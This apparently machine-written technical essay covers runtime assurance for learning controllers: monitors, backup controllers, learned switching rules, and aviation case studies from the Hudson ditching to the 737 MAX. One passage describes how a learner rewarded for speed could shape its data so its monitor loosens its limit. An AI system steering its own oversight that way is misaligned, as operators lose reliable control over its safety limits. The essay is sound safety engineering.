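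According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the aircraft was in this protection mode from 150 feet down to the water. In the last 50 feet, the captain pulled the stick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the touchdown. An Airbus simulation indicated that the computers damped those final commands, and the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* states that the protection "inhibited the flare". The angle of attack at touchdown was between 13 and 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 for that weight and flap setting. The aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second, whereas the ditching certification had assumed 3.5.

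Those few degrees could have slowed the descent. If lift had roughly equalled weight and had risen in proportion to the angle of attack, 3.5 more degrees would have increased lift by about a quarter. One second of that extra lift would have cut the descent rate by 8 feet per second. This is an upper estimate, because lift rises more slowly near a stall and the extra drag would have slowed the aircraft further.

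The NTSB put more weight on airspeed. The captain thought he was holding a safe speed, but over the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above the stall. The low-speed warning probably did not sound because ground-proximity alerts took priority over it. The NTSB concluded that the difficulty in holding speed led to high angles of attack, which contributed to the difficult flare, hard touchdown and fuselage damage. It also found that the protections let the captain pull fully back without risking a stall, and that the aircraft gave the maximum performance available for its weight and configuration at that moment. To address the damping, the NTSB proposed teaching pilots about it.

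The ditching is therefore a mixed example. The captain knew he was about to land on water with no second attempt, which no ordinary flight limit takes into account. But he was wrong about his airspeed, and so about how close he was to a stall, which the limit protects against.

### Limits that a pilot can override

Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, such as the 777, have softer limits. The controls become heavier near the edge of the envelope, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it. With limits like these, the captain might have used the remaining 3.5 degrees, but he might also have stalled a few metres above the river.

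Soft limits make sense for pilots because pulling against a heavy control takes deliberate effort. A learning system can issue a larger command with no extra effort, so a limit that gave way to larger commands would not constrain it. Engineers who want a movable envelope for learning systems therefore require evidence before they move it, such as measurements of the disturbances, a demonstration that a particular manoeuvre is safe, or training runs that show when the monitor needs to intervene.

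### Updating the disturbance bound from flight data

Fisac and colleagues start from the same kind of model as the invariance theorem, $\dot x = f(x,u,d)$, and treat the disturbance as an unknown function of the state, $d(x)$, so its bound can vary from place to place. This partly answers the sceptics' worry about a drone that starts flying close to buildings, because data from open air need not set the bound near buildings.

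During flight, the system measures how its state changes and subtracts the change that the model predicts. The remainder is a measurement of $d$ at that state. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve with error bars to scattered data, then gives an estimate $\bar d(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every state. The new disturbance bound is

$$\hat D(x) = [\,\bar d(x) - z\,\sigma(x),\;\; \bar d(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\,]$$

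where $z$ depends on the confidence the designers want, for example 1.96 for 95%. If the disturbance has several components, each gets its own interval. A computer then recalculates the recoverable set from the new bound.

A case with one measurement shows how the error bars behave. Suppose the initial estimate is zero everywhere, with standard deviation $s$, and a sensor with noise $\sigma_n$ measures a disturbance $\hat d$ at one state. At another state, whose disturbance has correlation $\rho$ with the first, the method gives

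$$\bar d = \rho\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_n^2}\,\hat d, \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

With $s = 1$ and $\sigma_n = 0.5$, the standard deviation at the measured state falls from 1 to 0.45. At a state whose correlation with the measured one is only 0.1, it stays above 0.99. The system therefore becomes more confident only about states similar to those it has visited.

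The formula for $\sigma$ does not contain the measured value $\hat d$, so a surprising reading shifts the estimate but leaves the error bars as narrow as an expected reading would. Fisac and colleagues deal with this by refitting $s$, $\sigma_n$ and the correlations whenever they compute a new bound, but the error bars can be too narrow between those updates.

In the earlier example of a vehicle approaching a wall, the assumed braking of 6 m/s² could come from brakes that deliver 8 m/s² with no disturbance, minus an allowance of 2 m/s² for disturbances. If data from many stops on a dry road then give an estimated loss of 0.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% bound runs from about 0 to 1, and the monitor can assume 7 m/s². It can then wait to act until the vehicle is about 31 metres from the wall, instead of 36.4.

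The same method can tighten the limit. If the vehicle measures a deceleration of 4 m/s² on a wet stretch, with the same uncertainty, the monitor uses only 3.5 m/s² there. It then acts at about 61 metres, which is more than the 53.5 metres that the wet road requires.

### What remains guaranteed

The original theorem covered every disturbance within a bound that the designers assumed to be correct. Here, the bound is correct at any one state with a chosen probability, $p$. The probability that it is correct over a whole path can be much lower, as it was for the 13 measurements in Wan and colleagues' example. How much lower depends on how similar the disturbances at neighbouring states are.

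Fisac and colleagues also prove that the bound does not have to be correct everywhere. Let $V(x)$ be the smallest margin to the limit that the system will have if the backup controller takes over at $x$ and faces the worst disturbance within the bound. For the vehicle, $V$ is the distance left between it and the wall after full braking. Suppose the bound is correct at every state where $V$ equals some value $\alpha \ge 0$. If the backup controller takes over while $V$ is at least $\alpha$, then $V$ never falls below $\alpha$. Before $V$ could fall below $\alpha$, the system would have to pass through a state where $V = \alpha$, and there the backup controller can stop $V$ from falling.

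For example, if the bound is correct wherever the vehicle has exactly 5 metres to spare, it can be wrong closer to the wall without causing a crash, provided the backup controller takes over before the margin falls below 5 metres. It is difficult to find out whether such a value of $\alpha$ exists. The strongest version of the method estimates the probability that there is one between the present state and the edge of the recoverable set, and switches to the backup controller when that probability drops to a threshold. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe forever, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points, too few for a useful estimate in most cases.

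Fisac and colleagues therefore offer a test that needs less computation. It calculates the probability $\lambda$ that the bound is correct at the present state, given all the measurements so far, and switches to the backup controller if $\lambda$ falls below a threshold $\lambda_0$. The guarantee is weaker, because the backup controller stops the safety margin from shrinking only at that moment, and only with probability at least $\lambda$. They describe the test as a useful heuristic that does not ensure safety globally.

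The two parts of the method also run at different speeds. Recomputing the recoverable set can take seconds or minutes, and sometimes has to happen offline, while the test needs less computation and runs continuously. Between updates, the test can make the system more cautious at once by taking control away from the learner, but only a full recalculation can expand what the learner is allowed to do.

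The researchers tried this on a small quadrotor that had to learn to follow a vertical path between the floor and a height of 2.8 metres. It began in mid-air with an untrained controller and never crashed while learning to fly. In a second experiment, it started with a cautious bound and gradually enlarged its recoverable set. The researchers then switched on a fan, which produced a force new to the quadrotor. When the real-time test was running, the quadrotor retreated from the disturbed air, but without the test the fan could drive it into the ground.

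The fan experiment is good evidence that an updated bound needs a fast check alongside it. But the safety model had only two variables, height and vertical speed, and a motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's full state. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both the recoverable-set calculation and the Gaussian process scale poorly as variables are added.

### Leaving the assured region with a way back

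Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, keep the disturbance bound fixed but let the learner leave the region in which the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Before each excursion, the learner must submit a plan that returns the system to that region.

The procedure works much like a predictive filter, except that the learner has to supply the escape plan. The monitor accepts the learner's next command only if the plan leads back to the assured region under every disturbance within the bound. Otherwise, it carries out the rest of the last accepted plan from storage, then hands over to the backup controller. Abate and colleagues prove that a system that starts in the assured region never breaks its safety rule under this procedure.

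The safety rules can cover the order of events as well as forbidden states. In the test, a person drove a one-tenth-scale car past an imaginary clock tower, 2.54 metres from the start, and had to be going faster than 2 m/s on passing it. The backup controller could only brake. Before the tower, the assured region therefore contained the positions $x$ and speeds $v$ from which the car could still stop in time:

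$$v \le 1.66 - 0.69\,x$$

The highest speed this allows is 1.66 m/s, at the starting line. A car confined to the region could never reach 2 m/s, so it could never pass the tower.

The researchers delayed the driver's commands by a quarter of a second so that the monitor could treat them as a plan. The driver first proposed a run that would pass the tower fast enough, and the monitor let the car leave the region. The driver then sent commands that might have made the car too slow. The monitor rejected them and used the stored plan, and the car passed the tower fast enough. The backup controller could only brake, which would have been the wrong response by then.

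A more capable learner is an advantage under this approach, because it can find ways back to the assured region that a weaker planner would miss, and the monitor only has to check them. Abate and colleagues also suggest adding each newly reached state, with its verified return plan, to the assured region, so that the region would grow during operation. They did not test this in the car experiment.

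The monitor checks each plan against the designers' model. If the model overestimates the grip, the monitor may accept a plan that ends in a crash, and a learner that searches through many plans is more likely to find such a plan. Advance demonstration makes the envelope less restrictive without correcting the assumptions behind it.

### Learning when to switch

Engineers can also train the monitor itself. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) did this in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* for a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace. The backup controller switched off the rotors and opened a parachute. The researchers set the random wind so that, without a monitor, the drone left the box on about a quarter of its flights.

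One study compared a learned drone monitor with a simple rule that opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the edge of the box it had to stay inside. The simple rule treats a drone hovering near the edge the same as one flying towards it with the wind behind it. The learned monitor used distance, speed and wind together, and it consistently balanced staying inside the box against avoiding unnecessary parachute landings better than the simple rule did.

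During training, the monitor lost 1 point if the drone left the box and $\alpha$ points if the monitor opened the parachute. If the parachute always kept the drone inside, the best rule would be to open it roughly when the probability of leaving exceeded $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the monitor would keep the parachute closed at risks of up to about 10%. This deliberately trades some safety for convenience, and is much weaker than a guarantee that the drone will never leave the box.

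Training was also difficult because a parachute landing is irreversible. Reinforcement learning usually involves trying random actions, and a flight has hundreds or thousands of steps. If the monitor chose at random on 1% of steps and opened the parachute on half of those, 99% of thousand-step flights would end in a parachute landing. The researchers therefore started the monitor's training with data from the fixed-distance rule.

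Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to use the untrusted controller as much as possible while still forbidding every unsafe state. They gave the monitor up to $r_{\max}$ points per step for reaching that goal, with later points discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and set the score for an unsafe state at

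$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

where $n$ is the number of states, or in practice the longest permitted run. The most that any run can earn is $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The division by $\gamma^n$ makes the penalty larger than this even if the unsafe state comes at the end of the run. With the $\gamma$ of 0.995 and the 400-step runs in most of the experiments, the penalty is nearly 1,500 points, against total possible earnings of 200. The best-scoring rule must therefore be safe if any safe rule exists.

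They compared their trained monitors with a reachability rule, which calculates the states that the untrusted controller could reach and switches if any of them is unsafe. In 100 randomised trials of each scenario, neither method had a safety failure. The share of time for which each let the untrusted controller fly or drive was:

| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another in a straight line | 65.3% | 19.5% |
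| Vehicle following a leader round curves | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers in formation, with an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

In the aircraft scenario, the learned rule also decided in under 4 milliseconds in timing tests, while the reachability rule took almost 200. But the results are less impressive as evidence of safety. The proof covers the best possible rule, which training only approximates. The researchers tested successive versions of the network and kept the best performer among those that had been safe. With no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, while aviation can demand a rate of one in a billion.

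The learned rule also depends on the controller it supervises. Miller and colleagues show why with a system that has a start state, a second state and a crash state. The untrusted controller repeatedly moves the system to the second state and back to the start. If the backup controller takes over in the second state, the system crashes. A monitor based on the recoverable set therefore never lets the untrusted controller act, because its first move would put the system in a state from which the backup controller can't recover. The optimal rule always lets the untrusted controller act, which is safe as long as that controller keeps returning the system to the start.

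A new version of the untrusted controller might not make that move, and the backup controller could not help. The original theorem avoided this problem by holding for any controller. In Abate and colleagues' scheme, the monitor would already have stored the return move and could make it without the learner. A learned switching rule needs new evidence whenever the controller changes, which is a serious drawback if that controller keeps learning.

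### Data that the learner chooses

All this assumes that the new data describe the conditions in which the system will need its limit. Suppose the limit has been revised using accurate measurements from a thousand stops on dry roads, and the monitor now waits until the vehicle is 31 metres from the wall before intervening. If the road is wet, the vehicle hits the wall at up to 13.3 m/s, compared with up to 11.7 m/s under the original limit.

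Fisac and colleagues' method guards against this when the new conditions are part of the state. For example, the error bars stay wide on a stretch of road that the vehicle has never driven. But the method treats the disturbance as fixed at each state, so it cannot distinguish yesterday's dry road from today's wet one at the same position and speed. The researchers suggest giving recent measurements more weight where conditions change slowly, though a rain shower may change the road too quickly for that to work.

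The learner also influences where the data come from. If its reward depends on saving time, it gets more reward once the monitor lets it brake later. Training over several updates could therefore reinforce whatever behaviour led the monitor to loosen the limit, such as braking mainly where the grip is good. This could happen without any intention to deceive, even if all the measurements are accurate. The quadrotor experiment did not test this problem, because its learner only had to follow a set path.

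### Assuring a monitor that learns

Runtime assurance lets engineers prove the safety of a simple monitor instead of a complicated controller, but training the monitor makes that proof harder. The network Miller and colleagues used in the aircraft scenario has 644,611 adjustable parameters, and under the ASTM standard a monitor needs the level of assurance that the learner's task would have required.

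Lazarus and colleagues avoided neural networks for this reason. Their monitor scores two actions, opening the parachute and continuing, each as a weighted sum of nine quantities, and picks the one with the higher score. Engineers can inspect all 18 learned weights and calculate exactly when the monitor will act, though they still have to show that the rule works outside the simulator. If the weights stay frozen in service, regulators can treat the monitor like any other frozen system, but a monitor that keeps updating would face the same certification problem as an adaptive controller.

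### Tightening at once, loosening after review

The pressure to loosen a limit grows as the learner improves. If a weak learner would have braked at 40 metres anyway, a limit at 36.4 has no effect. If a better one could safely brake at 25, the operator loses time on every trip and can show the loss. The possible benefit of the limit is a crash that does not happen, which is much harder to show. A clean record does not show whether the limit is needed, because a system that has always stayed within the limit has produced no data about what happens beyond it.

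These methods also make it easy for the operator to yield to that pressure. Lowering $\lambda_0$ makes Fisac and colleagues' safety test intervene later, and raising $\alpha$ makes the drone's monitor slower to open the parachute. Either change may be reasonable, but the person who makes it should not be the one who gains most from the extra performance.

One remedy would be to let the system tighten its limit automatically but require an independent reviewer to approve any limit looser than those already approved. Loosening needs this review because a mistake can kill people, whereas an unnecessary tightening usually only reduces performance. Fisac and colleagues' method already has part of this asymmetry, because only the slow recalculation can enlarge the recoverable set. But neither they nor the other three groups require independent approval of the result.

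With such a review, engineers could verify each looser limit before it entered service, much as they verified the first one. The learner could no longer enlarge its own envelope in flight, as the quadrotor did, and some of the performance gain would be delayed. Reviewers would also need to approve several limits in advance, such as one for dry roads and one for wet. Otherwise, a vehicle that slowed for a wet patch might have to stay slow until someone approved a faster limit. The monitor would then need a reliable way to detect that the road was dry again without depending on the learner, whose report it could not safely trust.

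Even tightening the envelope immediately can be too late. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and detects the water 45 metres from the wall. It needs 50 metres to stop, so it is already outside its new recoverable set and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. If it brakes immediately, it hits the wall at about 6 m/s, roughly half the impact speed possible under the old limit. It would have had to measure the grip at least 5 metres earlier to avoid the crash.

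## Whether fixed bounds have held in flight

Several aircraft have flown with fixed limits or a monitor restraining a controller that engineers could not fully verify. The limits mostly held, but this is weak evidence about learning systems more capable than their monitors, because nearly all the controllers were simple adaptive laws, ordinary autopilots or human pilots. The closest cases are the neural networks that have flown fighter aircraft since 2022, and their operators have published little about how often the limits intervened. The worst accidents happened when a protection system acted on false sensor data.

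### The Space Launch System's adaptive gain

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for its Artemis missions to the Moon, has an ordinary gain-scheduled autopilot with a small adaptive part added. The adaptive part multiplies the autopilot's steering command by a number, with a separate number for each of roll, pitch and yaw. When the number is 1, the command is unchanged.

*Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) lists three rocket losses that this kind of adaptive control might have prevented. The first Pegasus XL failed in 1994 because its designers had modelled the aerodynamics poorly. A Conestoga failed in 1995 because its designers had the wrong frequency for one of its bending modes, and a modelling error also led to the loss of the first Delta III in 1998. NASA therefore wanted adaptation for cases where the designers' model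 is wrong, which are the cases that worry sceptics of fixed envelopes.

If one simplifies a filter and leaves out the limits, the multiplier $k_T$ obeys

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\dot k_T = K_e\,y_e - K_s\,y_s - (k_T - 1)$$

The multiplier rises with the signal $y_e$, which grows when the rocket responds differently from a reference model. It falls with $y_s$, which measures high-frequency activity in the steering command, usually a sign that the rocket is bending or its fuel is sloshing. The last term pulls the multiplier back to 1. The constants $K_e$ and $K_s$ set the strength of the first two terms, and $c$ sets how fast the multiplier adjusts. If $K_e y_e$ stays at 0.4 and $K_s y_s$ at 0.1, the multiplier settles at 1.3. Once both signals vanish, its difference from 1 decays as $e^{-ct}$.

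VanZwieten and colleagues write that adaptive designs from the early 1960s for the X-15 and the X-20 spaceplane inspired the damping term, $y_s$. The X-15's MH-96 always operated near the edge of instability, whereas the SLS raises its gain only when the rocket is tracking badly. One of the SLS's design principles was to avoid raising the gain to the point of oscillation.

In the published design, the multiplier is limited to between 0.5 and 2.0, so it can at most halve or double the autopilot's gain, a change of about 6 decibels ($20\log_{10}2 \approx 6$). NASA's guideline for launch vehicles already requires the ordinary autopilot to stay stable if its gain rises or falls by 6 decibels. A constant multiplier within these limits therefore can't make a correctly modelled rocket unstable.

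That argument doesn't cover a multiplier that changes during flight, because a system can be stable at every fixed gain and still become unstable when the gain varies. In *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017) describe NASA's separate, stricter test for this, which allows any variation over time within the limits. They call the limits a fail-safe measure and recommend narrowing them if the rocket's margin turns out to be smaller.

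Both checks assume the designers' model of the rocket is accurate. If the engines' steering is 1.5 times as effective as modeled, an autopilot designed with a margin of exactly 2 has a margin of about 1.33 left, and a multiplier of 2.0 would make the rocket unstable while still within its limit. The damping term should lower the multiplier before that happens, but then safety depends on the adaptive part working properly as well as on its bound.

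Engineers found the damping term the hardest part to analyse and used an approximate frequency-based method for it. The stability proof covers only the terms that raise the multiplier and return it to 1. It applies to a modified version of the algorithm, which led NASA to change the design.

Ordinary simulations also barely tested the adaptive part. NASA randomly varied about 450 properties of the rocket and its surroundings, but the ordinary autopilot worked so well that the adaptive part made almost no adjustments. The engineers therefore wrote 48 extreme cases to find where it would fail. In one, the steering and the bending of the rocket reinforced each other enough that the steering actuators would have worn out without adaptation. With adaptation switched on, the multiplier fell and the actuators survived. In other simulations, adaptation increased gain margin by about 5 decibels on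 average, a factor of about 1.8, but reduced phase margin by about 5 degrees.

### From an F/A-18 to the Moon

In 2013 NASA put a prototype of the SLS flight software in an F/A-18 fighter. Another controller suppressed the jet's pitch response and made it behave like the much more sluggish rocket, including simulated fuel slosh and bending. In each run, the aircraft started about 35 degrees nose-up and pitched down at 0.75 degrees per second for about 70 seconds. It flew roughly 100 of these trajectories (VanZwieten and colleagues give 95 in one place and more than 100 in another), some with wind shear or failed steering actuators. The engineers also deliberately made one of the F/A-18's own structural vibrations unstable, and the software's adaptive part brought it under control.

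NASA also worried that an astronaut steering by hand and an adaptive controller might work against each other, because both adjust how strongly they correct the same error. In *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, Hanson, Miller and colleagues had two test pilots fly 25 trajectories, some with adaptation and some without. On an early run without adaptation, one pilot reported that any attempt at tight control led to oscillation. He later flew more gently and gave the same configuration a better rating. Hanson and colleagues warn that such changes in technique can make comparisons between test cases misleading. Engineers would have the same problem when testing a limit around any controller that is still learning.

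The rocket itself first flew on 16 November 2022, without a crew, on Artemis I. The multipliers stayed within 10% of 1 throughout the ascent, except in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the two boosters were burning out unevenly. NASA had expected that, and the response stayed well within the range its simulations had predicted.

The adaptive part was more active in roll than the simulations had predicted. VanZwieten and colleagues think the likely cause was friction in the bearings on which the main engines swivel. Wall, Russell and colleagues report that the steering system had already missed its performance specification and departed from its modelled behaviour during an engine firing on the ground. The designers' model was wrong in at least one respect, but the rocket had enough margin to tolerate the error.

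Artemis I was a poor test of the limits because the multipliers were far from them for most of the flight, but it was a good test of whether the adaptive part would interfere with a rocket that was working normally.

NASA then launched four astronauts on the rocket on 1 April 2026 (*Artemis II Flight Update*, 2026). Adaptive control was probably active. In *Guidance Modifications and Enhancements for Space Launch System Block-1* (2020), Hawkins and Ahmad expected the guidance, navigation and control algorithms to be "largely similar" on Artemis I and Artemis II. NASA later published a list of changes to the rocket for Artemis II. The list includes better navigation and earlier booster separation but does not mention adaptive control. Neither source says outright that adaptation was switched on, so Artemis II is weaker evidence than Artemis I.

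The adaptive part changes one number per axis and cannot plan, so it is not more competent than the people who bounded it. It can respond to something the designers left out, such as friction, but only by steering harder or more gently. The SLS supports Wilkinson and colleagues' cautious proposal that engineers verify a permitted range for each learned value, but it doesn't test whether a monitor can contain a learner that controls the whole vehicle.

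### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, takes control of the whole aircraft. Research on it began in the mid-1980s, according to Hook and Skoog in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. The US Air Force installed the system in its F-16 fleet in 2014 and 2015, and the F-35 followed in late 2019.

The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began to escape now. It compares this path with a simplified profile of the terrain ahead, allowing for uncertainty in both. When there is almost no time left to escape, it checks that its data are sound and takes over. On the F-16 it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.

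A rough calculation shows how much height this takes. If the aircraft is diving at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, needs $t_r$ seconds to roll level and then pulls $n$ times the force of gravity, it loses about

$$h = v\,t_r\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{(n-1)g}\,(1-\cos\gamma)$$

An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 m/s loses about 188 metres of altitude during a 1.5-second roll and about 213 more during a 5 g pull-up, so the system has to act at least 400 metres above the ground. If the aircraft could manage only 4 g, perhaps because of heavy stores under the wings, it would need about 70 metres more. The limit could therefore fail if the backup controller doesn't perform as the designers calculated.

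The Auto GCAS designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to impede the pilot, and only third to avoid collisions, which is its purpose. Fighter pilots often fly low deliberately and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them, so Auto GCAS waits until a pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so. Unlike the monitor in the invariance theorem, it will miss some crashes, which the designers accepted in return for very few needless interventions.

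Hook and Skoog credit the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving nine lives by about 2020, and the total has since reached at least a dozen. In one case, made public by the US Air Force in 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the diving aircraft up. These rescues are the best flight evidence that a simple monitor can save an aircraft from its main controller. But a count of rescues doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

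Auto GCAS typically rescues a pilot who is unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. A fighter pilot normally understands the situation far better than the system does, but in those cases the monitor is the more competent of the two. Its record therefore doesn't show how well it would stop an alert controller from crashing into terrain missing from the monitor's map. Pilots can also override the system, an ability that a designer would be unlikely to give an untrusted learner.

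### Neural networks in fighter aircraft

The X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA, can imitate the handling of other aircraft and lets engineers test experimental controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) plans how to keep a possible test safe, in which a neural network would fly the X-62A, or a similarly equipped Learjet, into formation with another aircraft.

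The proposal included several layers of protection. A barrier-function filter would alter the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The aircraft would also restrict the experiment to a small part of its normal flight envelope. If the experiment went outside that part, automatic "safety trips" would switch off the network and its filter and restore the normal flight controls. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time and would have room to recover, because the full envelope extended beyond the restricted one. The other aircraft could be simulated at first, so that a collision would do no damage.

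With this arrangement, the filter doesn't have to be perfect, because the trips would also catch some of its mistakes. But an aircraft can be flying at a normal speed, height and load while heading for another aircraft. The trips wouldn't catch this, so if the filter misses it, only the safety pilot is left to prevent a collision.

Neural networks have since flown the X-62A in a harder task, practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force put them in control of the aircraft from December 2022, and the dogfights took place in 2023. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and, according to DARPA, never had to take over during the dogfights. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. Runtime assurance should make such frequent changes possible.

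In a simulated dogfighting contest that DARPA ran in 2020, a learned controller beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds, but it had perfect information about its opponent, which no real aircraft has. DARPA did not announce who won the real dogfights with the X-62A, so the public can't tell whether the networks in that aircraft also flew better than the pilots who supervised them.

DARPA's announcement also gave no count of automatic interventions, so it is hard to tell what the flights tested. If there were none, the flights showed that the networks behaved well but not whether the limits would contain a network that behaved badly. Frequent interventions would make the flights good evidence for the limits but worse evidence for the networks. The sample is small in either case. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed a pilot to take over, the true rate could still be as high as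 13% per flight at 95% confidence, and this calculation treats the software as a single system even though it was changing.

Singletary and Cohen have since developed their barrier-function system for the same aircraft, and other manufacturers have begun to fly learned controllers. In 2025 Saab let an AI agent from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in practice engagements beyond visual range, again with a safety pilot on board. The US Air Force's YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, which first flew that year, carry no pilot, so software or a remote operator has to provide the protection that a safety pilot provided on the X-62A.

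### Several monitors on one drone

Auto GCAS guards against one danger. Hook and Skoog describe how NASA extended the idea to small drones, which also have to avoid other aircraft, stay out of forbidden airspace and find somewhere to land if the engine fails. They preferred a separate monitor for each danger to a single large one, because several simple monitors are easier to verify. According to Hook and Skoog, the FAA's interest in this work led to the working group that wrote the first version of ASTM's F3269 standard.

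Separate monitors can issue conflicting commands. Suppose a drone is flying towards a hill with another aircraft just above it. The ground monitor commands a climb, and the traffic monitor commands the drone to stay low. Either recovery would work if the other danger were absent, but there may be no manoeuvre that avoids both. The invariance theorem assumes a single backup controller that respects the whole envelope, so proving each monitor safe on its own doesn't prove that the drone is safe.

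NASA used a component it called the "moral compass", which compares the consequences that the monitors report and gives control to the monitor reporting the most serious one. Protecting human life can take priority over saving the drone, and safety over the mission. An integrity manager checks whether the data are consistent and the components are working properly, and a second switch selects the response when they are not.

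Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, flew a related system at NASA's Langley Research Center. Its monitors ran independently of a commercial autopilot on an eight-rotor drone. When several dangers occurred together, the system chose the response with the highest priority:

| Danger | What triggers the response | Response | Priority |
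|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of navigation | Too few satellites, or too uncertain a position | Land immediately | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately | 1 |
| Loss of the pilot's radio link | Signal below a set minimum | Fly to an assigned landing place | 2 |
| Nearby obstacle | Less than 50 feet (15 metres) away | Hover | 3 |

Another monitor combined the chance of losing control with the number of people below. If the drone was likely to fall where it could kill someone, the system commanded it to land.

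In the first 61 flights, between August 2021 and July 2022, the system only recorded what it would have done. In the next 54, up to October 2023, it commanded the autopilot. In the flights that Ancel and colleagues describe in detail, the system responded to each hazard, and the pilot then flew the drone past the hazard and let the autopilot continue. The buildings and crowds were simulated, so a mistake would not have harmed anyone.

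These flights mainly tested the list of harms and the timing of the response. Some of the safety margins were small. The obstacle monitor compared positions twice a second, so a drone flying at 10 m/s could come 5 metres closer before the monitor detected that it had crossed the 15-metre line. The drone would then have to brake at about half the acceleration of gravity to stop in time. At 5 m/s it would need only a fifth of that braking. A trigger distance that increased with speed, as in the wall example, would give faster drones more room to stop.

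The ranking can also lead to bad choices. A drone that loses satellite navigation over a crowd is told to land at once, even if it could have drifted clear first. The autopilot in these tests only followed waypoints and had no objective that would reward it for flying close to a limit, so the tests don't show whether a planner would exploit such gaps.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when it suddenly pitched nose-down. A smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, many because they weren't wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling.

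The aircraft was flying normally. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of the aircraft's three air data units had begun sending short spikes of false values, some of which put the angle of attack at about 50 degrees when the true value was around 2. The flight computers' stall protection pushed the nose down, as it should have done if the angle had been real.

The A330's designers had planned for bad data. When one unit's value jumped away from the others, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, which dealt with a single spike of any size. But the computers could accept another spike if it was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. Nobody had thought of that pattern when they specified the software.

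In the terms of Al-Eryani's theorem, the two good units gave the A330 enough information to find the true state, but its computers did not use that information correctly. Better software could therefore remove the fault, and Airbus changed the algorithm. No software could have helped in the wet-road example, because the monitor lacked the information it needed.

The captain was flying by hand and pulled back on the sidestick at once, but at first the aircraft didn't respond. For those moments the software enforcing the limit had more authority than the captain, even though the captain judged the aircraft's state more accurately. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million hours of flight by A330s and the similar A340s. That is a good record for a fixed protection, but it comes from decades of flying by pilots and autopilots that normally stay well away from the stall.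 A learning system that often flew close to the limit would depend on the protection much more.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX accidents were far worse. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor showed too high an angle of attack.

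Boeing added MCAS because the larger engines on the MAX changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. When the angle became too large, MCAS moved the entire horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high.

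MCAS did not compare the two sensors, although a comparison would at least have shown that one of them was wrong. It therefore did not meet the assumption that a monitor has correct information about the system's state, and unlike the Airbus protection, it had no scheme for handling a faulty reading.

MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees per activation, a limit Boeing had raised from 0.6 during development. But after the pilots used the electric trim switches to undo the movement, MCAS could activate again five seconds later, and Boeing had set no limit on the total movement. If a crew undoes 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the remaining half-degrees add up to 4 degrees after eight activations. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. Designers of a learning system's envelope can make the same mistake if they limit the size of each command but not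 the accumulated effect of many commands.

Boeing also counted on the crew to recognise the fault within seconds and switch off the electric trim, much as engineers had relied on the X-15's pilot to disengage the MH-96. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force on the tail, and they switched the electric trim back on.

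Both protections limited people rather than learning systems. The accidents show that a monitor with bad data can override a more competent controller. The same could happen to a learning system that assessed the situation correctly.

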